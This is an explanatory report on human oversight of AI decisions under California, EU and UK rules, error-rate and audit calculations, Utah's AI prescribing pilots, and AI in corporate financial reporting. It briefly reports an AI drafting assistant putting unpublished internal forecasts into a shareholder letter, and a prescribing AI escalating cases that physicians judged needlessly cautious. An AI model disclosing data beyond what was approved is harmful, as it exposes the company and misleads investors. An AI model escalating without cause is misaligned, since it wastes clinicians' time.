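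If the reviewer fails the test, the decision counts as automated, which may still be lawful but brings further duties. The company must explain its use of the technology beforehand, and must usually let people opt out of it or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

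Under California's rules, an employer doesn't have to let applicants opt out of automated hiring decisions if it uses the technology only to assess whether they can do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant can therefore receive a fully automated rejection and have no right under these rules to a human reviewer, though she can still ask how the system reached the result.

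The rules can also affect call centres. California's definition of lending includes instalment plans, so an AI that refuses a customer's request to pay in instalments may be making a significant decision, but telling a customer when a parcel will arrive is not one.

### Hiring and credit under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for certain high-risk uses of AI, listed in its Annex III, even if a person makes the final decision. For most companies, the important ones are screening job applicants, evaluating employees, helping decide on promotions and dismissals, and assessing an individual's creditworthiness. Sales forecasting and suggesting replies to call-centre staff aren't on the list.

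Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The company must also tell job applicants or borrowers that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them.

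The supplier of a tool that ranks job applicants would have to let recruiters see what a ranking is based on and overrule it. The employer would have to assign oversight of the tool to a recruiter who understands it and has the authority to overrule it. An employer that assigned oversight to an intern with no say in hiring would breach Article 26, even if the supplier had designed the tool well.

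Conscientious human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't exempt the tool from the AI Act. According to National Law Review, AI used for recruitment or performance evaluation may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the decision. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting applications by date, but not systems that profile people.

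The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. The EU published the change nine days before the old deadline, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Employers and lenders still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

The new duties apply to a system already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. An employer that buys a screening tool in 2026 could therefore keep using it without becoming subject to them. But suppliers often replace the models in their products, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

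### AI that deals with financial customers

Financial supervisors generally hold a firm responsible for what its AI does, without requiring a person to approve every message. Under its Consumer Duty, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty covers a chatbot's replies as well as a clerk's, but doesn't specify which ones a person must check. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq argues that suitable staff should be able to judge whether customers get the results the firm intended, as well as whether the system works. It also warns that human review won't fix a badly designed system.

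A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance requires member states to give customers a right to human intervention from 19 June 2026. A customer dealing with a chatbot can ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The directive doesn't require firms to check what the chatbot tells customers who don't ask for a person.

The ICO has also begun to address AI agents that handle personal data. In October 2026 it said that a company should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and match its permissions and approval thresholds to the risk, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Like Singapore's IMDA, it mentions human approval for high-risk actions, which at a bank could include closing a customer's account. These are the regulator's expectations for now, and it plans to use the responses to its consultation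 in future guidance.

### Can a required reviewer become a formality?

A serious objection to requiring human involvement is that it may give companies a reason to appoint a reviewer in name only. Under Article 22, the UK Act and California's rules, the duties for automated decisions do not apply to a decision with enough human involvement, so paying someone to click "approve" may look cheaper than running an appeals process.

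Some evidence suggests that human oversight falls short in practice. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers use automated recruitment tools and found that they often rely on them without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-Making*. The ICO's own *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is across the UK, and poor oversight may come from ignorance of the rules as well as from attempts to avoid them.

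The legal tests are meant to prevent this by looking at the reviewer's actual role instead of her job title. According to National Law Review, routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR. In California, if a person takes part in an automated decision but doesn't meet the three conditions, the company must explain what that person does. An employer therefore can't just tell applicants that "our team reviews every application" if the team only confirms the scores. Under SCHUFA, a court can also ask how often the final decision differed from the score.

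Checking how often a reviewer agrees with the AI is useful but can mislead. A reviewer who agrees in 98% of cases may be approving cases without reading them, or may be carefully checking a system that is usually right. To show the difference, a company could record which documents the reviewer opened, how long she spent on each case and why she overruled the AI. Even then, a reviewer with authority and enough time can miss errors because of automation bias.

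Enforcement also depends partly on people noticing that something is wrong. The Dutch investigation of Uber followed complaints from 171 people. A driver who loses his account knows it immediately, but a rejected job applicant may not know that AI scored her application or that the manager who signed the rejection letter never opened the application.

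## How reliable must AI be before its work can go out unchecked?

AI work can go out unchecked once the AI's error rate is below the task's break-even rate. At plausible costs, a company can leave an internal forecast note unchecked even if the AI gets nearly one note in ten wrong, but a published figure needs an AI that is wrong less than once in a thousand. Showing that an AI's error rate is that low takes thousands of audits. The calculation helps only where the law lets the company decide whether to review the work.

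### The break-even error rate

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the break-even error rate with a model borrowed from naval search theory of the 1940s. It needs three quantities, all in minutes of working time:

- k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once the checker has found it.
- c is the cost of an escaped error, meaning the time someone later spends dealing with it.

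The break-even error rate is k / (c − R).

Suppose a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that contains one. In her first minute she has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it. If only one draft in 100 contains an error, that minute has a one-in-500 chance of finding anything. Finding an error saves c − R, because she spends R on the repair and nobody has to spend c later. On average, the minute therefore saves more time than it takes only if c − R is more than 500 minutes. Equivalently, if catching an error saves 500 minutes, checking is worthwhile only if more than 1% of the AI's drafts contain an error.

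Every row of the table uses k = 5 and R = 10 minutes. Lijo works out the board paper row, and the other two rows use the same formula with a smaller and a larger cost.

| Output | Cost of an escaped error (c) | k / (c − R) | Break-even error rate | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal forecast note | 60 minutes | 5 / 50 | 10% | 29 |
| Board paper | 600 minutes | 5 / 590 | 0.85% | 352 |
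| Published figure | 6,000 minutes | 5 / 5,990 | about 0.08% | about 3,590 |

Lijo does not measure c, so each company has to estimate its own. A rough estimate is often enough. If an error in a board paper wastes five hours instead of ten, the break-even rate rises from 0.85% to 1.7%, which rarely changes the decision. The estimate of 6,000 minutes for an error in a published figure is probably too low, however. At 60 euros an hour, that is 6,000 euros, and a wrong number in a quarterly report could easily cost 100 times as much. The break-even rate would then be less than one error in 100,000 figures.

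The formula rests on five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The checker searches steadily, so an error she has not yet found is equally likely to turn up in any minute.
- A repaired draft is correct.
- She knows how often the AI is wrong, and checks for as long as keeps the total cost lowest, including the later cost of escaped errors.
- She decides beforehand how long to check, and doesn't stop at the first error.

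A board paper with 40 figures can easily contain two errors, so the first assumption is a simplification. Lijo relaxed two of the other assumptions. If the checker stops at the first error, slightly fewer errors escape. If her chance of finding an error rises or falls as she keeps checking, the exact results for checking time no longer hold.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet, because people seldom know the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI gets 10% of board papers wrong and the checker believes it gets 1% wrong. She saves about 12 minutes of checking per paper, but the extra errors she misses leave the company 33.5 minutes worse off. If she instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, the company loses only about seven minutes. A company that has to guess should therefore assume that the AI makes more errors than it appears to. An AI reviewer in Lijo's own experiment also let more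 errors through when it trusted a draft too much, which strengthens the case for caution.

### Why a better model saves time before it improves quality

In Lijo's model, a company that buys better AI mostly gets the same number of errors in its finished work, with less checking. The table shows this for board papers.

| Share of AI drafts with an error | Best checking time per paper | Errors that escape per 1,000 papers |
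|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 5 |

The checker stops when another minute of checking is no longer worth it, which happens when the chance that the paper still contains an error she hasn't found falls to 0.85%. With a better model she reaches that point sooner, but the remaining chance of an error is still 0.85%. Once the AI's error rate is below 0.85% before any checking, she doesn't check at all, and further improvements in the model mean fewer errors get through.

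Each time the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, checking time falls by the same amount. For published figures, going from 10% to 1% saves 11.5 minutes per figure, and so does going from 1% to 0.1%. Lijo has not yet tested the prediction that quality stays flat, and a real checker who gets tired or bored may behave differently.

In the model, making work easier to check improves quality. Suppose the AI links every number in a board paper to its source page, and k falls from five minutes to one. The break-even rate falls to 0.17%, and about 1.7 errors per 1,000 papers go undetected instead of 8.5. The company should then check the work of an AI with a 0.5% error rate, which it was right to leave unchecked before. For a finance department, better source links may therefore be worth more than a better AI model.

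### How many clean audits are enough?

A company estimates the AI's error rate by auditing its drafts. If the AI were wrong in 0.85% of board papers, the break-even point, the chance of 352 correct papers in a row would be about 5%. A company that audits 352 papers and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at or below 0.85%. For small error rates, dividing three by the rate gives the approximate number of error-free audits needed for the same confidence, so it takes about 300 to show that the rate is at or below 1%.

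Evidence of reliability is easiest to collect for the tasks where the company needs it least. An analyst can audit 29 forecast notes in a few weeks. A company that has AI draft ten board papers a month needs almost three years to collect 352, and one that publishes 60 AI-produced figures a quarter needs about 15 years to reach 3,590. There are also legal reasons to review published accounts, however many audits the company does.

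These numbers assume that the auditors find no errors. If they find one among the board papers, the required sample rises from 352 to about 560. In the earlier invoice example, a clerk corrected nine of 1,200 codings, an error rate of 0.75%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 1.3%. That is low enough if a wrong coding takes an hour to sort out, because the break-even rate is then 10%. The same result would not be enough for a board paper, because the true rate could be above the break-even rate of 0.85% even though the observed rate is below it.

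Lijo gives a small example of an AI whose work could have gone out unchecked. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 one-page briefs with figures from companies' quarterly filings, and a program compared every figure with the filings and found no errors. That puts the error rate below 2.1%. At the experiment's costs, the break-even error rate was 4.5%, and about 67 clean audits are enough to show a rate below that. A second AI reviewed 20 of the drafts and found nothing to correct, and drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the brief alone. Lijo admits that counting the briefs as 140 separate audits is generous, since they came from only 20 sets of filings.

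### Releasing only the answers that score highest

An AI that is too unreliable overall may still be reliable on some of its answers. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a way to find those answers and release only them. One AI writes an answer, and a second AI gives it a score between 0 and 1 and some feedback. The first AI then revises its answer, for up to ten rounds. The company decides which score is high enough as follows:

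1. It sets the error rate it will tolerate among released answers, and how sure it wants to be of staying below it. Cho and Sun chose 5% and 90%.
2. It lists the possible release rules. Each combines a minimum score with a maximum number of rounds, for instance "release the first answer that scores at least 0.95 within four rounds". Three scores and ten round limits give 30 rules.
3. It runs the AI on pilot tasks and assigns one of the minimum scores to each task at random. When an answer reaches that score, an expert grades it right or wrong. If none does, the task counts as one for a person.
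4. For each rule, it calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were 5%. If that is very unlikely, it approves the rule.
5. From the approved rules, it picks the one that releases the most answers. If it has approved none, every task goes to a person.

Suppose a rule released 100 pilot answers and the experts found one error. If the true error rate were 5%, there would be about a 3.7% chance of finding one error or none. This result would be convincing if the company were testing only one rule. With 30 rules, a bad one is much more likely to look good by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence. In Cho and Sun's case study, this probability had to be about 1.1% or lower for a rule allowing all ten rounds to be the first one approved. A hundred answers with no errors would have passed.

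Cho and Sun tried the method on MultiHiertt, a public collection of questions about companies' financial reports. One question asks how much a segment's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest, so the AI must find the right segment and year before calculating. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the answers, and GPT-6 Luna scored them. The first answers were right 53.60% of the time, and the tenth-round answers were right 88.65% of the time. Releasing every answer after ten rounds would therefore have let through more than twice as many errors as the company tolerates.

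The table shows results on 1,000 questions that Cho and Sun kept out of the pilot. The results for their own method are averages over 30 repetitions. The cut-offs in the last three rows use no expert grades and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Release rule | Expert grades | Questions answered without a person | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
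| Cho and Sun's method | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Score of at least 0.90, three rounds in a row | None | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Score of at least 0.95, five rounds in a row | None | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Score of 1.00, three rounds in a row | None | 1.30% | 0% |

All four cut-offs at 0.90 and 0.95 broke the 5% tolerance, and the two that required repeated perfect scores automated at most 1.30% of questions. With 5,000 grades, Cho and Sun's method nearly always chose the rule that releases the first answer with a perfect score within ten rounds. With 1,000 grades, it approved nothing in 27 of the 30 repetitions, although that rule was available and safe. Lower cut-offs let through far more answers, so at most about one grade in eight was for an answer that the perfect-score rule would release.

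The 1.20% error rate is based on little data. The perfect-score rule released answers to 250 of the 1,000 questions, and three were wrong. Cho and Sun used the collection's own answers and a corrected automatic grader rather than having experts grade thousands of answers by hand. They also left out 377 questions whose right answer they couldn't determine reliably, and a finance department would have to deal with questions like those.

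Grading 5,000 answers takes a lot of time if it lets only a quarter of the work go out unchecked. If grading an answer takes about as long as handling a question, the company needs about 20,700 further questions to recover that time. But if staff already check every answer, grading adds little work, provided that they record each verdict. The method therefore suits frequent tasks that staff still review in full, such as answering routine questions about supplier accounts.

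Cho and Sun also tested their method on 1,676 harder questions, where it approved no rule at the 5% tolerance, even with 800 grades. The perfect-score rule had an error rate of only 1.48% on the pilot questions, but there were too few grades to prove that the true rate was below 5%. At a 10% tolerance, the method approved that rule in 22 of the 30 repetitions and automated 10.63% of questions on average. In a simulation, the method needed 600 grades when the AI's error rate was five percentage points below the tolerance, but 16,300 when it was only one point below.

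### How Utah loosens its review of AI prescriptions

The US state of Utah has applied staged review to real patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review for an AI made by the start-up Nolla Health, which writes first-time prescriptions for acne. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and covers eight creams and gels, but no pills. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the stages are:

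- For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
- For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews it in a weekly check afterwards.
- After the 500th patient, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The first stage keeps a human in the loop. The second stage is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a patient may have used a cream for several days before the physician looks at the prescription.

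To advance, Nolla needs the AI to agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Five disagreements among the first 100 patients would meet that threshold, but the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. If the physicians found no errors, a review of 100 patients would show with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below about 3%, and a review of 500 that it is below about 0.6%.

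The AI must also catch every "hard stop", a case it should pass to a physician at once because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. This condition matters more, but the first stage may hardly test it. If only five of the first 100 cases are hard stops and the AI catches all five, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the AI misses fewer than 45% of hard stops.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Such tests help, but they provide less evidence about how the AI will handle patients who photograph their faces badly or leave out part of their medical history. KSL gives the size of the second stage as about 500 patients, not 400.

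For acne creams, 95% agreement may well be enough. HealthDay lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects, and if sorting out a wrong cream takes an hour, the break-even rate is about 10%, the same as for the forecast note. Utah requires a higher agreement rate where mistakes are worse. For the company Legion's AI, which renews psychiatric medicines, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the Utah Department of Commerce lets review drop to a monthly random sample.

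Early results from a third company, Doctronic, suggest that such requirements can be hard to meet. Its AI renews prescriptions for common medicines. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. They wanted more information, such as laboratory results, on the other 9%, so these weren't necessarily errors. The AI also passed 28% of requests to a physician, who found almost a third of those escalations overly cautious. About nine requests in 100 therefore took up a physician's time unnecessarily, which the agreement rate doesn't reflect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but at that point a licensed practitioner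 still had to authorise every request.

### What a low error rate can hide

The formula uses the average cost of an escaped error, which can hide a rare but very large loss. Suppose that out of 1,000 wrong payments, 999 take an hour each to sort out, at 60 euros an hour, and one costs two million euros. The break-even rate is 10% if the company leaves out the expensive payment and about 0.24% if it includes it. The formula also treats one loss of two million euros as equal to 2,000 losses of 1,000 euros, although a small company might survive only the smaller losses. Audits are unlikely to reveal the problem in advance. If such a payment occurs once in 10,000, a sample of 352 has about a 3.5% chance of containing one. A cap on what the AI may pay limits the loss even if nobody knows how often such errors occur.

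Auditors also miss errors. If they find 80% of the errors in board papers, 352 clean audits show an error rate below about 1.06%, not 0.85%, and the company needs 440 clean audits to show a rate below 0.85%. Some errors, such as a plausible figure from the wrong year, are much harder to spot than others. If auditors hardly ever find a type of error, more audits of the same kind won't help. Checking whether a physician agrees with the AI can also leave errors undetected if she sees the AI's choice before making her own.

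Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while the two AI models and the mix of tasks stay the same. The mix often changes without anyone deciding it should. For example, a company might audit invoice coding from March to June and then drop the review. In December it might receive its annual insurance bills, which have to be spread over two financial years and were not among the invoices it audited.

A change of model is harder to notice, because the supplier may not announce it. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that a provider's update can silently change how a company's AI behaves, and recommend testing continuously instead of once before release. The risk is real, although they work for Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy with an interest in selling such work.

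Strictly speaking, updating the model resets the count of clean audits to zero. A company can recover some of the evidence with little work by keeping the documents it has audited and their correct answers, then running the new model on those documents. It should also add recent documents so the set reflects its current work.

The random sample that a company keeps checking after it stops requiring approval will also reveal a problem, but how quickly depends on the sample's size. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, a company that checks 100 items a month has a 99% chance of finding at least one error in the first month, provided that the checkers spot every error in the sample. If it checks ten items a month, the chance is 40%. A rule such as "check 10%" therefore works much better for a task with 1,000 items a month than for one with 100.

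## Why would a company let finance staff forecast with AI but not publish reports with it?

A wrong forecast usually does little harm while it stays inside the company. Staff can revise it the same day, and within a few months they will know how far off it was. Mistakes in a published report are more serious because investors trade shares based on it, executives certify it, and the company has to correct errors in public. The rule needs care because a forecast can end up in a public report, and AI can help write a report without publishing it.

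### From the ledger to the published report

Suppose a listed company that sells coffee machines is working out what it spent on deliveries in the third quarter. On 30 September its ledger, the record of all its transactions, shows 3.1 million euros. One carrier has not yet sent its September bill of about 200,000 euros, so the accountants add that amount as an accrual, a cost recorded before the invoice arrives. The total becomes 3.3 million euros.

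The table shows what AI may do with this figure under one plausible policy. Much of the policy follows COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). COSO is a committee of five accounting, finance and auditing associations, and its framework is the one companies use most to assess their controls over financial reporting.

| Step | What happens to the delivery costs | What AI may do | Who approves |
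|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Staff compare the ledger with the carriers' invoices | Match entries alone if its confidence is high | An accountant approves the rest and checks a sample |
| Month-end close | Staff add the missing 200,000 euros | Propose the accrual | The controller, who runs the accounts |
| Forecast | An analyst estimates 3.6 million for next quarter | Calculate, compare scenarios, revise | Nobody, while the forecast stays internal |
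| Variance commentary | The analyst explains why costs exceeded the budget of 3.0 million | Draft an explanation | The analyst, after asking the logistics manager |
| Draft report | The figure goes into the quarterly report | Draft text and look for inconsistencies | The controller |
| Sign-off | Executives take responsibility for the report | Collect the supporting documents | The chief executive and chief financial officer (CFO) |
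| Publication | Investors see the figure | Nothing, since it has no access to the filing system | A named person releases the report |

For reconciliation, COSO gives the example of an AI agent that posts a match to the ledger only if its confidence score is above a tested threshold. Several people have to approve any change to the threshold. Otherwise one person could lower it and let thousands of unchecked entries into the accounts.

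Approval works less well when the AI leaves something out. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI recorded accruals automatically from each supplier's past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI failed to record the monthly cost. Staff noticed only when they compared the month's costs with what they had expected. The omission delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the next month. Approving every entry would not have caught the error, because the missing cost had no entry. The team added an alert for changes in billing patterns, and a controller now reviews the logic behind the accruals at every close.

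When AI drafts the variance commentary, it can calculate that deliveries cost 10% more than planned, but it may attribute the increase to fuel prices. The real reason may be that the company moved its warehouse further from its customers, which the ledger doesn't record. The logistics manager would know this, so the analyst should ask her before the explanation goes into a report.

An AI that drafts reports can also disclose figures the company hasn't published. In another of COSO's examples, an assistant drafting a quarterly letter to shareholders included unpublished internal forecasts. The company then blocked it from inserting unpublished figures unless the investor relations team had validated them. If the same AI forecasts and drafts reports, the company therefore needs to limit its access to the forecasts when it drafts, as well as have a person read the draft.

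### Why is forecasting the easier case?

People who use a forecast know that it may be wrong. If an analyst learns on Tuesday that a carrier is raising its prices, she can change Monday's forecast and tell the two or three colleagues who have seen it.

A company can also test forecasts against the results it records anyway. Suppose the AI forecasts delivery costs of 3.6 million euros for the fourth quarter, the analyst forecasts 3.45 million, and the company ends up spending 3.75 million. The AI was off by 4% and the analyst by 8%. One quarter is too little to judge by, but with monthly forecasts the company would have 24 comparisons after two years, all on its own data. COSO recommends comparing forecasts with results regularly. In one of its examples, a company retrains its forecasting model or returns to an earlier version if the error exceeds a set limit for two periods in a row.

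A published cost isn't checked against later results, as a forecast is. If the company spent 3.2 million on deliveries in the third quarter but reported 3.3 million, nothing that happens in January will reveal the mistake. Somebody has to look for it, and may find it years later or never.

Small errors also matter less in a forecast. In FM Magazine's *5 mistakes companies make on AI policy*, the Excel trainer Liam Bastick describes using Excel's COPILOT function to project the sales of five products over five years. The result looked convincing, but one cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, and every figure in the final year was wrong. An error of 20 is less than 0.1%, far smaller than the uncertainty about sales five years ahead. In published accounts, the same error could leave a column that doesn't add up.

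Some of Bastick's other errors were more noticeable, but a colleague couldn't trace them because the function didn't show its calculations. He recommends AI tools that write ordinary Excel formulas instead. This is a sensible condition even for internal forecasts, since it adds no work for the analyst and makes the forecast much easier to check.

The break-even error rates calculated earlier are about 10% for an internal forecast note and less than 0.1% for a published figure because an error in a published figure has worse consequences.

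### Why is publishing harder?

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and CFO of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

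The EU's Transparency Directive requires a similar statement with a listed company's annual and half-yearly reports. The people responsible, identified by name and position, must declare that to the best of their knowledge the accounts give a true and fair view. Neither law forbids a company to draft its report with AI, but both require a person to vouch for the result.

The CFO of the coffee-machine company can't check every delivery herself. She signs because she trusts the company's controls, such as the accountant's review of invoices that the AI couldn't match. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, management must assess these controls every year, and at larger companies the external auditor gives its own opinion on them.

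The auditor's questions about AI depend on how the accountant uses it. COSO distinguishes between two cases:

- The accountant approves the AI's matches by looking only at the AI's output. The company then relies on the AI as part of its control, and has to document the prompt, the settings and the model version, and how staff resolved exceptions.
- The accountant matches all the invoices again, or a sample of them, and records the result. The company doesn't rely on the AI in this sense, so it may need less evidence about how the AI works.

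The second accountant spends more time each month, but the company has less to prove about its software. External auditors also often ask for a list of the AI tools that affect financial reporting and the reasons for each tool's risk rating, according to Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026) in *AI for ICFR*. All three work for Crowe, an accounting and consulting firm that sells help with financial reporting controls. They add that auditors want evidence from the whole reporting period, so a successful test when the company introduced the tool isn't enough.

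The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has not written detailed rules on AI in financial reporting. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said in June 2026 that the technology was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance. Dusza was also worried that employees at all levels now build their own AI tools, whereas only a small group could change the older systems.

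His office said in an early December statement that management is responsible for the accounts and can't pass that responsibility to a technology supplier, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026). It added that companies so far use AI mainly for work such as accounting research and reviewing documents, although some have begun to use it in closing their books and in internal controls. A company that keeps AI out of its published reports is therefore going further than the SEC requires.

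Correcting a published report also has worse consequences than correcting a forecast. If a US-listed company concludes that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has published, it must announce this within four business days. The share price may fall, and investors who bought at the higher price may sue.

### When does a forecast need the stricter rule?

Many companies give investors guidance, which is a forecast of what they expect to earn or spend. If a CFO uses an AI forecast to tell investors on a call that delivery costs will be about 3.6 million euros next quarter, the number becomes public, and bank analysts may use it in their own estimates. US law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts if they identify them as forecasts and warn what could go wrong. Investors may still lose confidence in a company that misses its guidance, so a named person should approve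 the number before the call.

A forecast can also affect a company's accounts even if nobody announces it. Suppose the company paid 20 million euros for a delivery firm. Accounting rules require it to check whether the firm is still worth that much, and a common method is to forecast the cash the firm will bring in. If the AI's forecast is too optimistic, the company may keep valuing the firm at 20 million in its accounts when it should have reduced the value to 14 million.

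Elggren and colleagues put forecasting in their highest risk tier, together with manual accounting entries and estimates of what assets are worth. In this tier, they want a person to approve the AI's output before use. They put reconciliations one tier lower, where staff monitor the process and step in when there are exceptions. Their scheme covers forecasts that feed into financial reporting, so a company can follow it and still let an analyst use AI for a forecast that only her team will see.

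However, approving the final number may not be enough. *CFO Accountability Is Moving Upstream With AI Forecasting*, by the research and advisory firm Gartner, argues that a CFO's signature on an AI forecast no longer shows that she understands how the forecast will behave when conditions change. Gartner wants CFOs to control the assumptions and inputs as well as review the output.

For example, the delivery forecast might assume that carriers will keep adding a 6% fuel surcharge. While the surcharge stays at 6%, the forecasts are accurate and the CFO learns to trust them. If it rises to 15%, the forecast will be wrong, and she could not have seen that risk from the 3.6 million figure she approved. Accuracy in stable months, which makes forecasting look like the easier case, doesn't show whether the forecasts will be accurate when conditions change.

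The company could therefore keep a short list of assumptions, with a person responsible for each and a date for rechecking it. The CFO could also ask how the forecast changes if the surcharge doubles. COSO describes a finance team whose AI produced a distorted cash forecast because it used payment terms from an outdated customer contract. The team now requires its forecasting models to take payment terms from a checked, up-to-date collection of contracts. That would have prevented the error, which an executive who looked only at the cash total would probably have missed.

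Gartner's argument is sound for forecasts that lead to large decisions, though Gartner sells advice to CFOs and offers no data to support it. A weekly forecast that helps a manager plan shifts doesn't need a list of assumptions with an owner for each.

### Could AI draft the report if a person releases it?

Some policies let AI draft nearly everything and restrict only what the company releases. In Journal of Accountancy's *Drafting an AI policy that actually works*, Nicole Graham, a risk consultant at the insurance broker Aon, gives accounting firms similar advice. Staff may use AI for lower-risk work such as drafting internal memos, but AI shouldn't finalise or support decisions on tax filings or audit opinions without thorough human review and approval. The accountant who signs is responsible for the result. Graham writes for firms that serve clients, but a company's finance department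 could adopt the same rule.

The main reason to allow drafting is that a draft on the controller's computer hasn't misled anyone. Under a ban, the company would lose the time that AI saves on routine text, such as the description of how it values its inventory, which barely changes from year to year.

But a release limit relies much more on the final reviewer. An accountant who writes a paragraph herself looks up each number, so she knows where it came from. A controller who reads 80 pages of fluent AI text has to spot the one number taken from last year's report in a sentence that looks normal.

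The company can reduce this risk by having ordinary software, rather than the AI, insert the figures. For example, the AI writes "delivery costs rose to" and leaves a gap, and the software fills in 3.3 million from the approved accounts. The controller can then concentrate on whether the explanations are true and whether anything is missing.

Other checks can support a human reviewer. Financial Executives International's *FEI Releases "AI Framework"* (2026) announced guidance in which controllers and accounting chiefs of large US companies list four approaches that companies can combine: human review at important points, tests on data with known answers, comparison with a second AI model, and software that looks for unusual patterns.

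With these safeguards, the better policy is to let AI draft the report and have a person release it. A company without a reliable way to trace the numbers should limit AI's role in the report to spelling and layout for now. Either way, the policy should state whether it bans drafting with AI or only releasing an AI draft without approval, because employees could read "do not publish reports with AI" as either.

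### How well does AI do accounting work?

The best-known field study supports using AI in the early steps. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies and surveyed 277 accountants, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Accountants who used AI-based bookkeeping software finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. They also sorted transactions into 12% more categories, which makes the accounts more detailed but doesn't prove that the categories were right.

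Extensive AI users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics. AI users are also often reported to have supported 55% more clients a week. According to CFO Brew (2025), the number of different clients did not differ significantly, so AI users may mostly have served the same clients more often.

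The companies and accountants chose whether to use AI, and well-organised firms may both adopt new software early and close their books quickly. Nearly all the surveyed accountants also worked for the study's partner firm or used its software. Choi and Xie therefore planned an experiment with about 300 accountants, some with AI and some without. In a first pilot, people randomly assigned AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

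The study's findings also support keeping approval for difficult entries. Accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even when its confidence was low, according to MIT Sloan. Junior staff were more likely to do this, while senior accountants more often stepped in when the AI's confidence fell, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. The more experienced accountants also used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals. This is consistent with the policy in the table, which lets AI match invoices alone but requires the controller's approval for an accrual.

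AI did much worse when it worked without an accountant. In July 2026, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues) tested nine AI models on 160 month-end tasks from ten invented companies. Experts wrote the tasks, such as reconciling accounts and calculating accruals, and set an average of 14 criteria for each answer. Each model tried every task eight times. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Its lowest score was 51.0%, on accruals and similar schedules.

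No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight tries, which is about four tasks out of 160. No model got more than 21.5% of them right at least once. A model that is right once in eight tries is of little use for unattended work, because the company can't tell which try is right.

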